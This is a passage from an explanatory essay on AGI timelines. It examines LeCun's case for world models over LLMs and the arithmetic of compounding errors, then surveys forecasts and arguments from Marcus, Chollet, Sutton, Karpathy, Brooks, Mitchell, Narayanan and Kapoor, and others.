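These results support LeCun's claim that predicting in an abstract space can help a robot act, though the tasks are still simple, such as grasping, lifting and moving an object. The results also suggest that his method needs scaling, just as LLMs did, so world models may need large amounts of money, chips and robot data before anyone knows how good they can become. This is consistent with LeCun's position, since he objects to scaling LLMs in particular.

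### Errors that build up

An LLM writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose each token goes wrong independently with probability e, and a single mistake ruins the answer. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer is right about 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer about 0.7% of the time.

At 2,000 tokens, the same formula puts the chance of a correct answer at about one in 500 million. LLMs regularly write correct programs of that length, so either their error rate is much lower than 1% or the formula's assumptions are wrong. A lower error rate only moves the problem to longer answers. If e is 0.0001, a 2,000-token answer is right 82% of the time, but a 50,000-token answer is right only 0.7% of the time.

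The assumption of independence is the first to fail, because mistakes tend to occur together. A model might write ten answers of 500 tokens each, with no mistakes in nine of them and 50 wrong tokens in the tenth, where it misunderstood the question. Its average error rate would still be 1% per token, but 90% of its answers would be completely right, rather than the 0.7% that the formula predicts.

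A model can also recover from a mistake. Suppose that at each token a model on the right track has a 1% chance of going wrong, and a model on the wrong track has a 10% chance of correcting itself. As the answer gets longer, the probability of being on the right track settles at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%. If the model could never correct itself, the 10% would be zero and the original formula would apply. Reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer, often go back and change a step.

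Checking helps even more. If 0.7% of a model's 500-token answers are right, it needs about 152 attempts on average to get one right, or 76,000 tokens. Suppose a reliable checker can test the answer in five pieces of 100 tokens, and the model rewrites each piece until it passes. The model then writes about 14 pieces on average, or 1,400 tokens. It still makes as many mistakes per token, but few remain in the final answer.

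All this depends on a working checker. Computers can run programs and verify formal proofs, as LeCun acknowledged to Manyika, but they can't verify a business strategy or advice to a grieving friend. There the model has to judge its own work, and it may make the same mistake twice. The argument from compounding error is therefore a fair reason for caution about long tasks that nobody can check along the way, but it does not show that LLMs in general must fail at long tasks.

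World models have the same problem. To predict several steps ahead, they have to use their own predictions as inputs, so an early error affects everything after it. Garrido said in Seoul that errors can accumulate when a robot plans a long task. Zholus and colleagues train RoboJEPA partly on its own predictions to make it more robust to these errors. If this can work for a world model, it is hard to see why it could not work for an LLM.

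### Planning and choosing

LeCun thinks intelligent behaviour depends on predicting the results of possible actions and choosing among them. At another event in Seoul that month, he said this was necessary for any system that acts "in the real world or the digital world" (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He asked how anyone could otherwise be sure that the system would act safely or finish the task.

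The JEPA robots plan roughly as follows. The encoder turns a picture of the goal into numbers. The planning program then generates many sequences of movements, and the world model predicts where each would lead. The program keeps the sequences that end closest to the goal, generates variations on them and repeats. V-JEPA 2's robot arm carries out the beginning of the best plan, then plans again from a new image of the scene. This search takes time, which *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes as the trade-off for being able to handle tasks the robot has not trained for.

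LeCun told Gamble that LLMs don't search: "They just produce an answer, a token." But a reasoning model can try one approach to a problem and switch to another when the first fails, which is a kind of search carried out in text. LeCun has called this "a very, very inefficient way" to approach reasoning. He may well be right, but an inefficient method can still work if computing is cheap enough.

AI agents, which are LLMs that can use tools and take actions, can find out what an action does by trying it. A programming agent can run its code, read the error message and change the code. It doesn't need to predict the result accurately because it can undo a mistake. Trying an action is much less helpful when it can't be undone, such as deleting a company's records or driving into a busy junction. LeCun's argument that AI needs to predict the results of its actions is most convincing in those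 cases.

He has also said that LLMs are "completely incapable" of predicting the consequences of their actions. That is too strong, at least for predictions in words. An LLM can explain what will probably happen if someone pours a glass of water over a laptop, but that doesn't mean it can tell a robot how hard to grip the glass. *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world* (Jo, 2026) reports a more defensible claim he made in Seoul, that LLMs lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world.

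LeCun accepts that some systems built on LLMs search for answers by generating many candidates and using a separate neural network to rate them and pick the best. He told Manyika that such systems "are no longer pure LLMs". Their successes therefore don't count against his claim about pure LLMs, but this makes the claim less useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because the companies he criticises can add search, tools and anything else that helps.

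### Mathematics and programming

In Seoul, LeCun agreed that AI could prove mathematical theorems and pass professional exams. He treats mathematics and programming as exceptions to his criticism of LLMs. He has explained these exceptions in several ways, and the explanations lead to different expectations about what LLMs will do next.

If LLMs do well at programming and mathematics because manipulating symbols is itself a kind of reasoning, as LeCun told Gamble, they should also become very good at other work that consists largely of symbols, such as accounting, contract law and much of theoretical physics. If they do well because computers can check programs and proofs, which he mentioned to Manyika, the success could spread to anything a computer can score, including chip design and perhaps the movements of a robot in an accurate simulator.

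LeCun said in Seoul, according to Nam, that LLMs excel at predictable sequences such as coding and mathematics. This is the least convincing explanation, because a new proof isn't predictable in the way that the end of a familiar phrase is, even though each line follows from earlier ones. He seems to recognise this, since he exempted both fields from his remark that AI reproduces existing knowledge.

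Developers pay experts to write model answers for LLMs to learn from, and LeCun says this becomes "ridiculously expensive" as the range of questions grows. There will always be unusual questions that the training did not cover, and a system that seemed brilliant may fail on one of them. Automatic checking removes much of the cost because nobody has to write the answers, but his objection still has force in fields where such checking isn't available.

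LeCun could also be right about LLMs but wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. Even if LLMs can't fill a dishwasher, they might help researchers design a system that can. World models are software, and training them is applied mathematics. LeCun agrees that LLMs do well in both fields. If LLMs make that research much faster, human-level AI could arrive sooner than he expects, even if it works the way he says it should.

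### Forecasts for AMI Labs

FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gives an 80% chance that AMI will release its first public product or model between June 2027 and June 2030, with a median of March 2028. LeCun has sounded more optimistic at times. He told Wired that AMI planned to release its first models "quickly", and in July 2026 he told the BBC that he hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

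By August 2026 AMI had published theoretical papers on JEPA but no model that outsiders could download. Its exclusive partnership with the healthcare company Nabla could lead to a working product without a public release.

FutureSearch gives AMI a 21% chance of beating the leading LLMs on a benchmark, which would require AMI to release a system before 2028 and compare it with LLMs, not just with other world models. FutureSearch puts the chance of a first release during 2027 at about 40%. By these figures, if AMI does release something that year, it has roughly even odds of beating the best LLMs at something. FutureSearch thinks this is most likely in areas such as video planning and physical reasoning. But AMI's chief executive, LeBrun, describes world models as complementary to LLMs, so the company may not be trying to compete with them directly.

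The same forecast gives AMI a median valuation of $5.5 billion at the end of 2027, with a range of $4 billion to $18 billion, and nearly even odds that the company will not have sold shares at a new price by then. FutureSearch ranked AMI last among comparable start-ups, and the forecaster admits that this may be mainly "because I believe in LLMs and LeCun does not".

A world model that beat the best LLMs at physical reasoning would be good evidence for LeCun's account of what LLMs lack. If none does so before 2028, that will be only weak evidence against him, because he doesn't expect researchers to be convinced they are on a good path until 2031 at the earliest.

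## Other critics of language models and the dates they give

LeCun is one of several prominent researchers who think LLMs will not lead to AGI on their own. The others give dates for AGI ranging from about 2030 to 2200, and they disagree with him and with one another about what is missing.

### Gary Marcus

Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, wrote on X in May 2026 that AGI may be achievable, "possibly in the next decade", if researchers pursue three goals he thinks they have neglected. He added that if the field had followed all his advice from 2020, "we might actually have reached AGI by now".

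He gave that advice in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020). He wanted hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbols and have large stores of explicit knowledge, reliable reasoning and models of the situation they are in. For example, a system that managed a pharmacy's deliveries might store the fact that insulin spoils when it gets warm. If a driver reported that a van's refrigerator had failed at some point overnight, the system would have to reason from that incomplete report. It would also need a model of which boxes were in the van, and would have to update it when somebody moved one.

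One of his oldest examples shows why he wants symbols. Someone trains a small neural network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones. The network learns to copy even numbers it has not seen, but given 1111, it outputs 1110, because every number in its training ended in 0. A one-line program that returns its input copies every number correctly, because it uses a variable, a symbol that can stand for any number.

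Researchers use the term distribution shift when a system meets cases unlike those it was trained on. In October 2025 Marcus called it the core weakness of neural networks and said he had been writing about it for nearly 30 years. He took a June 2025 paper from Apple as confirmation that reasoning models had not solved it.

An LLM can now get around the copying problem by writing and running the one-line program. Marcus regards this as a success for his approach. In his interview with Antithesis, he said the big AI companies had quietly adopted symbolic methods while still claiming in public that scaling alone would work. His example was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which surrounds an LLM with ordinary software and tools.

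In his May post he wrote that in three years the field had gone a long way towards hybrid systems but had made little progress on knowledge, reasoning or world models. If researchers tackled those three one after another, and each also took three years, they would finish around 2035, which fits his "next decade". Working on all three at once could be quicker.

Progress on one of the three may have come sooner than he expected. In September ARC Prize reported that while solving unfamiliar puzzles, GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact notes on the state of the game and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building symbolic world models. He did not know how robust the ability was, and expected the model to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

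Astra's notes could also count against Marcus, whose plan was for researchers to design hybrid systems. If Astra learned to write symbolic models because OpenAI trained it for long enough, that supports the people who thought more training would produce whatever a model needed. Marcus complained that outsiders know too little about how Astra works to tell whether that happened.

He does not think the mathematical results of late 2026 amount to AGI either. After OpenAI published a large set of proofs in October, he wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that the system behind them "could be a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of automatic proof-checking that would not work outside mathematics. He thought OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to know which.

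In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but argued that AGI would not have needed an exceptional mathematician to guide it for months. The work also relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, and on a library of over two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He likened the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which did not lead to much else.

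His point about checking is strong, for the reasons LeCun gives for making an exception of mathematics. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software, translates and answers questions about tax.

Marcus's latest prediction is that AGI will not arrive in 2027. He called it his number one prediction at a conference in Dubai, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, a Turkish news report dated 7 December 2026. The prediction does not rule out AGI in 2028 or later, so it is compatible with what he wrote in May.

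In September Marcus had also rejected Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. In April 2024 Musk had expected AI "smarter than any one human" by around the end of 2025. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) replied that machines still struggle with many things that smart people can usually do, such as not making things up. He also mentioned writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, but most people can't do that, so a system could fail that test and still be AGI by Google DeepMind's median-human standard.

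### François Chollet

Chollet, who created the widely used deep-learning software Keras and co-founded ARC Prize, used to say that AGI was perhaps ten years away. In 2025 he shortened this to about five years, or around 2030. That is earlier than any date LeCun has given, although Chollet, like LeCun, thinks that scaling LLMs will not be enough.

*Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) reprinted Chollet's complaint that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". The remark, which circulated in late 2026, makes him sound gloomier than his latest estimate does, but he made it in 2024, before he shortened that estimate. He argued that LLMs had drawn attention away from other research, and that OpenAI's success had led the leading laboratories to stop publishing their methods.

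His criticism of LLMs rests on a definition of intelligence that he set out in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Intelligence, for him, is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, and the skills themselves are only its output. Leaving out some weighting, a system's score on a task depends on this ratio:

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose two systems learn to play a new card game equally well, and both start with 10 units of relevant knowledge. One needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. Their totals are 20 and 1,000, so by this measure the first is 50 times as intelligent. A developer can nearly always raise a system's skill by training it on more games, but the extra training also increases the total by which that skill is divided.

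Chollet therefore tests systems on puzzles they could not have practised. In the earlier versions of his test, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the system must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. He argues that such a test should assume only the basic knowledge that people have, for example that objects persist and can be counted.

The main criticism of Chollet's definition is that it measures too little. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may end up measuring skill at those puzzles, though it also notes that developers can't easily meet such a standard by collecting more training data. An employer may not care how efficiently a model learns. If a model drafts good contracts after reading ten million of them, the client still gets a good contract, and under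 OpenAI's economic definition it doesn't matter how much data the model needed. Much office work could therefore be automated before AGI exists by Chollet's definition.

The method he favours is program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a short program that fits the examples. For a puzzle in which every grid flips from left to right, the program might be a single instruction, "mirror". Harder puzzles need longer programs, and the number of possible programs grows rapidly with length. With 50 possible instructions, there are 50^10, or about 10^17, programs of ten steps. A computer that tried a million a second would need about 3,000 years to try them all.

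Chollet wants neural networks to guide the search. If a network could narrow each step to three plausible instructions, only 3^10, or 59,049, programs would remain, and the same computer could try them all in a fraction of a second. But the network would have to include the right instruction at every step, in puzzles unlike any in its training data, and neural networks are weak at this sort of generalisation.

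His five-year estimate assumes that program synthesis is the missing ingredient and that researchers can make it work by about 2030. Either assumption could be wrong even if he is right about LLMs. He brought his date forward after OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, did well on his original test, something he had thought LLMs could not do. He had called o3 a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks.

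### Richard Sutton

Sutton expects machines to match people and has given a 25% chance that researchers will "understand intelligence" by 2030. He seems to mean that they would then know enough to build AGI, though building it might take longer.

He objects that LLMs imitate people and have no goals of their own. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that an LLM can predict what a person would say but not what will happen in the world. In his view, a system has a goal only if some outcomes are better for it than others, and it can find out by acting which ones it gets.

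His other criticism is that LLMs don't learn from experience after their training ends. A waiter who brings the wrong dish sees the customer's reaction and does better the next evening. Developers normally stop changing an LLM's parameters before they release it. The LLM can keep notes on a mistake and read them later, but doing so doesn't change its parameters.

Sutton wants systems that learn continually by reinforcement learning, the training by reward that he helped to invent. His best-known contribution, temporal-difference learning, lets a system learn before the final result arrives. Suppose you expect to drive home in 30 minutes, but after 5 minutes you hit a traffic jam and expect to need 35 more, which makes 40 in total. A system that corrects a tenth of each error would raise its original estimate from 30 minutes to 31 at that point, before the drive is over.

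LLM developers now also use reinforcement learning, which weakens the criticism that their models have no goals, because a model trained this way learns to do whatever earns the reward. Sutton's point about experience holds up better, since this training also stops before release. Developers could narrow the gap by retraining their models every week on the results of real work, but that would still be far from learning from an experience while it is happening.

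Like LeCun, he thinks researchers should start with animals. He told Patel that if they understood a squirrel, they would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. If he is right, progress could look very slow for years and then very fast, because the step from squirrel-level to human-level intelligence would be short.

### Andrej Karpathy

Karpathy said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away, referring mostly to the time it takes to make an impressive system dependable. In the interview, *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, he said that AI agents were not yet good enough to do an employee's job. For example, they could not use a computer well or remember what people told them from one day to the next. He thought these problems were hard but solvable.

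He based his estimate of the time needed on his years leading the work on self-driving software at Tesla. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has its first "nine". The second nine is 99%, and the third is 99.9%. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he said, and in about five years there his team got through two or three.

At that speed, each nine takes 1.7 to 2.5 years. Going from 90% to 99.999% adds four nines, which would take roughly seven to ten years, close to his estimate for AGI. Each nine cuts failures to a tenth, so a graph of the error rate appears to show very fast progress even though each nine takes engineers the same amount of work.

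The extra nines matter because errors accumulate over an agent's many steps, as they do over an LLM's tokens. Without corrections, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 50-step job correctly about once in 200 attempts. At 99% it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time.

Driving may be a poor guide to other work, because a car has to be right the first time, while a draft report that is 90% right can still save its author an afternoon. Karpathy replied that serious software is more like driving than people assume, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions. This is true of a bank's systems, but less so of a program that sorts holiday photographs.

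Companies also add nines of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) at different speeds. Tesla had to record video of rare events on real roads, whereas a programming agent can attempt thousands of tasks overnight and use automatic tests to see which ones failed. If each nine took a year in software, four nines would take four years.

After the interview, Karpathy wrote that his ten-year estimate was five to ten times longer than those he heard at AI parties in San Francisco, but optimistic compared with those of people who deny that AI is making progress. He gave the estimate 11 months before OpenAI released Astra, so it is weak evidence of what he thought of the models of late 2026.

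### Rodney Brooks

Brooks, a roboticist who ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has given the latest date of the six. In Martin Ford's 2018 book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*, he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2200.

He published predictions for some nearer milestones in the same year. He expected no robot that seemed as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He predicted that a robot that understood people as well as a six-year-old does would not appear in his lifetime, by which he meant before 2050. These are earliest dates, so a dog-like robot in 2090 would be consistent with his prediction.

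His main evidence is how long inventions take to get from a demonstration into ordinary use. In 1987 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns had a van that could drive itself along an empty motorway. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, 33 years later, and most cars still need a driver. The delay came from what cars meet on ordinary streets but not on an empty motorway, such as roadworks, children, and police officers waving traffic through a red light.

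Brooks also thinks people misjudge machines by judging them as they would a person. Someone who can label a photograph as "people playing frisbee in a park" can also say roughly how big a frisbee is and whether you can eat one. In 2017 he pointed out that image-labelling systems could do neither, so it was a mistake to credit them with the rest of a person's understanding. Today's LLMs can answer both questions easily, so his example no longer supports the general warning, though the warning may still be sound.

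He is as doubtful as ever about robots. When Marcus asked him in 2026 about predictions of a billion humanoid robots, he called the idea a "hallucination". He said no humanoid robot in real use came close to a hundredth of a person's productivity, and that they were hardly improving, by less than 0.1 a year. If he meant a tenth of a percentage point a year, robots improving at that rate would take about a thousand years to match a person. He presumably doesn't expect the rate to stay constant, since his own date for AGI is much earlier.

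Slow deployment of robots is weaker evidence about when someone will invent AGI. A car maker has to build, insure and sell every vehicle, while a software company can give hundreds of millions of people a better model overnight. Brooks's evidence therefore matters most for definitions of AGI that include physical work, and much less for Google DeepMind's, which does not require it.

Karpathy and Brooks both base their arguments on self-driving cars, but Karpathy puts AGI a decade away and Brooks nearly two centuries. Karpathy thinks the remaining problems are hard but familiar, so he can estimate how long they will take from experience with similar work. Brooks thinks even a dog's intelligence is a distant goal, and that nobody can estimate how long the necessary discoveries will take.

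### Melanie Mitchell

Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives no date for human-level AI, but in an earlier interview she asked how anyone could expect it in just 20 or 30 years. She recalled a failed American military project to reproduce the intelligence of a cat.

Mitchell's best-known argument, made in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), is that other people's dates tend to be too early because of four fallacies. The field has a long history of this overconfidence. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, said in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years.

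The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for treating every success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

People also assume that whatever is hard for them is hard for machines. DeepMind's researchers described the board game Go as one of "the most challenging of domains" after their program beat a champion. Marcus replied that charades is far harder for a machine, because it takes acting, language and an understanding of what other people are thinking. This is another example of Moravec's paradox, which Mitchell says arises because we don't notice how complex our easiest thoughts are.

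The third fallacy is to describe a program in words that assume it has the ability it is supposed to demonstrate. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in 1976 about programmers who named the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND". He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether they could still convince anyone that it understood something. Mitchell finds the same habit in the names of tests. If a machine beats people on a "reading comprehension" test, newspapers report that it reads better than people, though it may only have found statistical shortcuts to the answers.

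The last assumption is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body. Mitchell has since become more cautious about this one. In March 2026 she told Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body, but that having one certainly makes learning more efficient.

LLMs have made parts of Mitchell's 2021 argument look dated. Her examples of things that are easy for people but hardest for machines included carrying on a conversation, which chatbots now do with hundreds of millions of people. The monkey comparison worked well for chess computers, but it works less well for a single model that can converse, write programs and help to prove theorems. But her warning about names has become more relevant, because companies now sell models that they say "reason" and "think".

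Her position in 2026 is close to LeCun's in several ways. She told Riley that people's intelligence is not all that general, and that much of the generality they do have comes from living among others. She thinks that making sense of new situations takes something like a collection of world models and the ability to see analogies between situations. In her view, LLMs don't have that capacity yet, which leaves open whether they could acquire it. She was also surprised by how fast AI had taken off.

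She is most critical of how people measure progress. She told Scienceline (2026) that none of the proposed tests for AGI is satisfactory, and that it would be misguided to say AGI has arrived when a machine can go online and make a million dollars. On Science Friday she pointed out that companies define AGI by "cognitive" tasks, which leaves out plumbing and roofing.

According to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she regards AI as an "alien intelligence" and wants to study it with methods that psychologists use on babies and animals. The story of Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, shows why such methods are useful. Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but a psychologist's experiment showed that he got the answer wrong whenever the questioner didn't know it. He had been watching people's faces and stopped tapping when they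 relaxed, which his correct answers alone would not have revealed.

### What they agree on, and what they don't

The table gives each person's most recent forecast and the year they made it, because no one forecasting in 2018 or 2025 could take the models of 2026 into account.

| | Expects AGI? | Latest date | Earlier position | Proposed route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Yes, if research changes direction | "Possibly in the next decade" (May 2026); not in 2027 (December 2026) | "Not imminent" (October 2025) | Neural networks combined with symbols, explicit knowledge and world models |
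| François Chollet | Yes | About five years (2025), so around 2030 | About ten years | Program synthesis guided by neural networks |
| Richard Sutton | Yes | 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030 | — | Continual reinforcement learning from experience |
| Andrej Karpathy | Yes | About a decade (October 2025), so around 2035 | — | Fixing the weaknesses of today's agents one by one |
| Rodney Brooks | Yes, but very late | 50% by 2200 (2018) | — | Long work on robots in real surroundings |
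| Melanie Mitchell | Leaves it open | Gives no date | Doubted that it could come in 20 or 30 years | World models and analogy, with better ways to measure progress |

Marcus says Sutton agrees with his criticism of LLMs, but the two men favour nearly opposite approaches. Sutton's best-known essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), argues that simpler methods using more computing have always eventually beaten systems with human knowledge built in. He thinks LLMs already rely too heavily on human knowledge, because they learn from what people have written. Marcus wants large databases of that knowledge and thinks LLMs don't hold it in a reliable form.

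Karpathy disagrees with Sutton about reinforcement learning. In his 2025 interview he called it "terrible", because an agent may work for a long time and then receive a single reward, from which it can learn almost nothing about which of its steps were good. Temporal-difference learning should help, but only if the system can estimate partway through how well the task is going. Karpathy also doubted that AI has to develop as animals do, and described today's models as more like ghosts that imitate people.

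The critics also disagree about world models. LeCun's are sets of numbers that a network learns from video, while Marcus wants explicit models that a program can reason over. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, and he made his name around 1990 by building robots that reacted directly to what their sensors detected, without a detailed internal model.

These conflicts should make anyone wary of the critics' more hopeful dates. If four routes excluded one another, at most one could have a better than even chance of being right, so the four people who proposed them could not all be right to give their own route such odds. In practice the routes overlap, and a successful system might borrow from several.

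Having several routes to AGI could also mean it arrives sooner. If each of four routes had an independent 20% chance of success within ten years, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. The chances are probably not independent, because all four routes might fail on the same unnoticed problem, and the figure would then be lower.

Agreement among these critics is therefore some evidence that LLMs fall short, but not for any particular replacement. If Sutton is right about the bitter lesson, simpler methods with more computing power will outperform Marcus's databases, even if both men are right about LLMs.

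## Critics who say AGI is the wrong thing to predict

Some critics think "When will AGI arrive?" is a bad question. LeCun and three co-authors have expanded his objection to the word "general" into a case against AGI as a goal. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the date matters little, because AI changes society only as people put it to use. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think the term "AGI" mostly serves the people who sell AGI or believe in it.

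### Is human intelligence general?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, whom many people consider the greatest chess player ever, is not actually good at chess. It is not very hard to write software that plays far better than he does, so he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the example of Carlsen to answer people who accept that each person is narrow but say that humans can specialise in anything. Carlsen has specialised in chess as successfully as anyone, and he still loses to a computer. They conclude that people adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in human evolution, but poorly to many others.

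This shows that people are far from the best possible chess players, but generality can also mean breadth, as it does for Agüera y Arcas and Norvig. In that sense, someone who learns chess, plumbing and Portuguese moderately well is general, even if a machine beats them at chess.

In December 2025 Hassabis wrote on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Elon Musk agreed. As Goldfeder and colleagues report the argument, Hassabis and Musk think the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory. In their view, the brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Universal intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and Hassabis doesn't say that people have it.

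Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people have neither kind. They doubt that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, limited memory, time and attention mean people can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

Hassabis and LeCun are both right, because Hassabis is describing what a brain could do without limits and LeCun what it can do in a lifetime. In principle, Carlsen could play as well as the best chess program by working through its instructions with pencil and paper. But if the program needed a billion simple steps for each move, and he did one a second without sleeping, each move would take him about 32 years.

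But most of the problems outside the sliver are not worth solving. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on 30 yes-or-no facts has to cover about a billion combinations of facts, and the number of possible rules has about 323 million digits. Almost all of these rules have no pattern, so the only way to learn one is to memorise about a billion answers. Chess is better evidence for LeCun, because it has patterns, people care about it and machines play it far better than people do.

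### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that nobody could build a truly general system. They cite David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 No Free Lunch theorem, which shows that, averaged over all possible problems, no method of learning or searching for solutions does better than any other.

For example, suppose a program is given a record showing that a light was on for the last two minutes, and must predict whether it will be on for the next one. If every possible sequence is equally likely, the light will stay on in half of the sequences that begin this way. Predicting "same again" is no better than predicting "it will change", however long the record is. In a real house, "same again" is nearly always right, because people don't switch lights at random. The theorem therefore rules out a method that beats others on every possible problem, but a method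 could still do well on most of the problems people have.

The paper also argues that if a system divides a finite amount of energy among an infinite number of tasks, each task's share approaches zero. This argument assumes that the system learns each task separately, but somebody who learns arithmetic can use it in accounting, carpentry and cooking. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning related tasks together can help, but say that it can also hurt when the tasks compete for the same parts of a model. They point out that some large models send each query to a specialised part, but a model with thousands of such parts might look exactly like AGI to a user.

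The paper sets three tests for a definition of AGI. It must be feasible, it must be consistent (anything called "general" must be general), and researchers must be able to measure progress towards it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, fails the first test because their range includes every computable environment. The definitions of Hendrycks and Chollet fail the second because they take people as the model of generality. OpenAI's definition appears twice in the paper's table, failing once because it covers only economically valuable work and once because the list of jobs to test would never stop growing.

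The second test is mostly about the name. If Hendrycks called his standard "educated-adult AI", the objection that it isn't general would no longer apply. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this reply, and answer that semantics matter when a field is choosing its goal, because researchers who think people are general may aim only to imitate them. That worry is reasonable, but people can still forecast when educated-adult AI will arrive.

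Their own goal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how fast a system acquires new skills. They expect specialised systems to do best, and write that the same AI should not fold both proteins and laundry.

SAI is in most ways more demanding than AGI. Google DeepMind's definition of AGI requires a system to equal the median person at most cognitive tasks, while SAI has to be able to surpass people at all tasks, including physical ones. SAI is less demanding in one respect, because it doesn't have to know how to do a task at the start. The paper's abstract sets a lower bar than its formal definition, covering only "anything important that we can do".

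The paper's own tests also raise problems for SAI. The No Free Lunch theorem is about methods of learning, so it rules out a system that is best at learning everything. It doesn't rule out SAI, which only has to learn tasks that people can do or would find useful, but it doesn't rule out most definitions of AGI either, because they also cover a limited range of tasks. SAI is also hard to measure. Researchers can time how long a system takes to learn plumbing, but the paper doesn't say how fast is fast enough, and its authors admit that they haven't defined which tasks count as useful. Until somebody settles both points, nobody can say when SAI will arrive or check whether it has.

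### AI as normal technology

Narayanan, of Princeton University, and Kapoor set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They explain in a companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, which they call the median outcome, but they don't give probabilities.

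Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* breaks their account of technological change into four steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and organisations and laws change to make better use of them. A forecast of AGI gives a date only for the first step. In 2027, for example, a laboratory might train a model that reads medical scans accurately, but somebody would still have to connect it to hospital records, persuade hospitals to buy it and decide who is liable when it misses a tumour.

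*AGI is not a milestone* (2025), an AI Snake Oil essay written after OpenAI released o3, contrasts AGI with the atomic bomb. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use affected the world at once. The essay predicts that AGI will have neither property. It argues that businesses and governments would have no reason to act differently if a company announced that it had built AGI.

They also think that some definitions of AGI describe conditions in the world rather than the machine's abilities. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. If society refuses, the AI can't do the job, however capable it is. So a new law could delay AGI, as OpenAI defines it, without any change to the AI itself.

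Narayanan and Kapoor give the Industrial Revolution as one example of slow change. Annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable because growth continued for decades. At 3% a year an economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 10% in about seven. They say that AGI might "maybe" lead to 10% growth eventually, but they think the slowest sectors would hold back the rest.

Software development shows how this can happen within a single job. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it. If a project takes 30 days and AI cuts the 10 days of coding to nothing, it still takes 20 days, so the team is only 1.5 times as fast. Narayanan thinks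 the other parts of the work may be growing. If they grew by a fifth, to 24 days, the team would be only 1.25 times as fast.

He also thinks companies have good reasons to be slow to adopt AI agents. An agent that is right 70% of the time might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, which a company could then safely give it. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task, which would make it almost useless for unsupervised work. Benchmarks usually give both agents the same score. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability by only five or ten percentage points.

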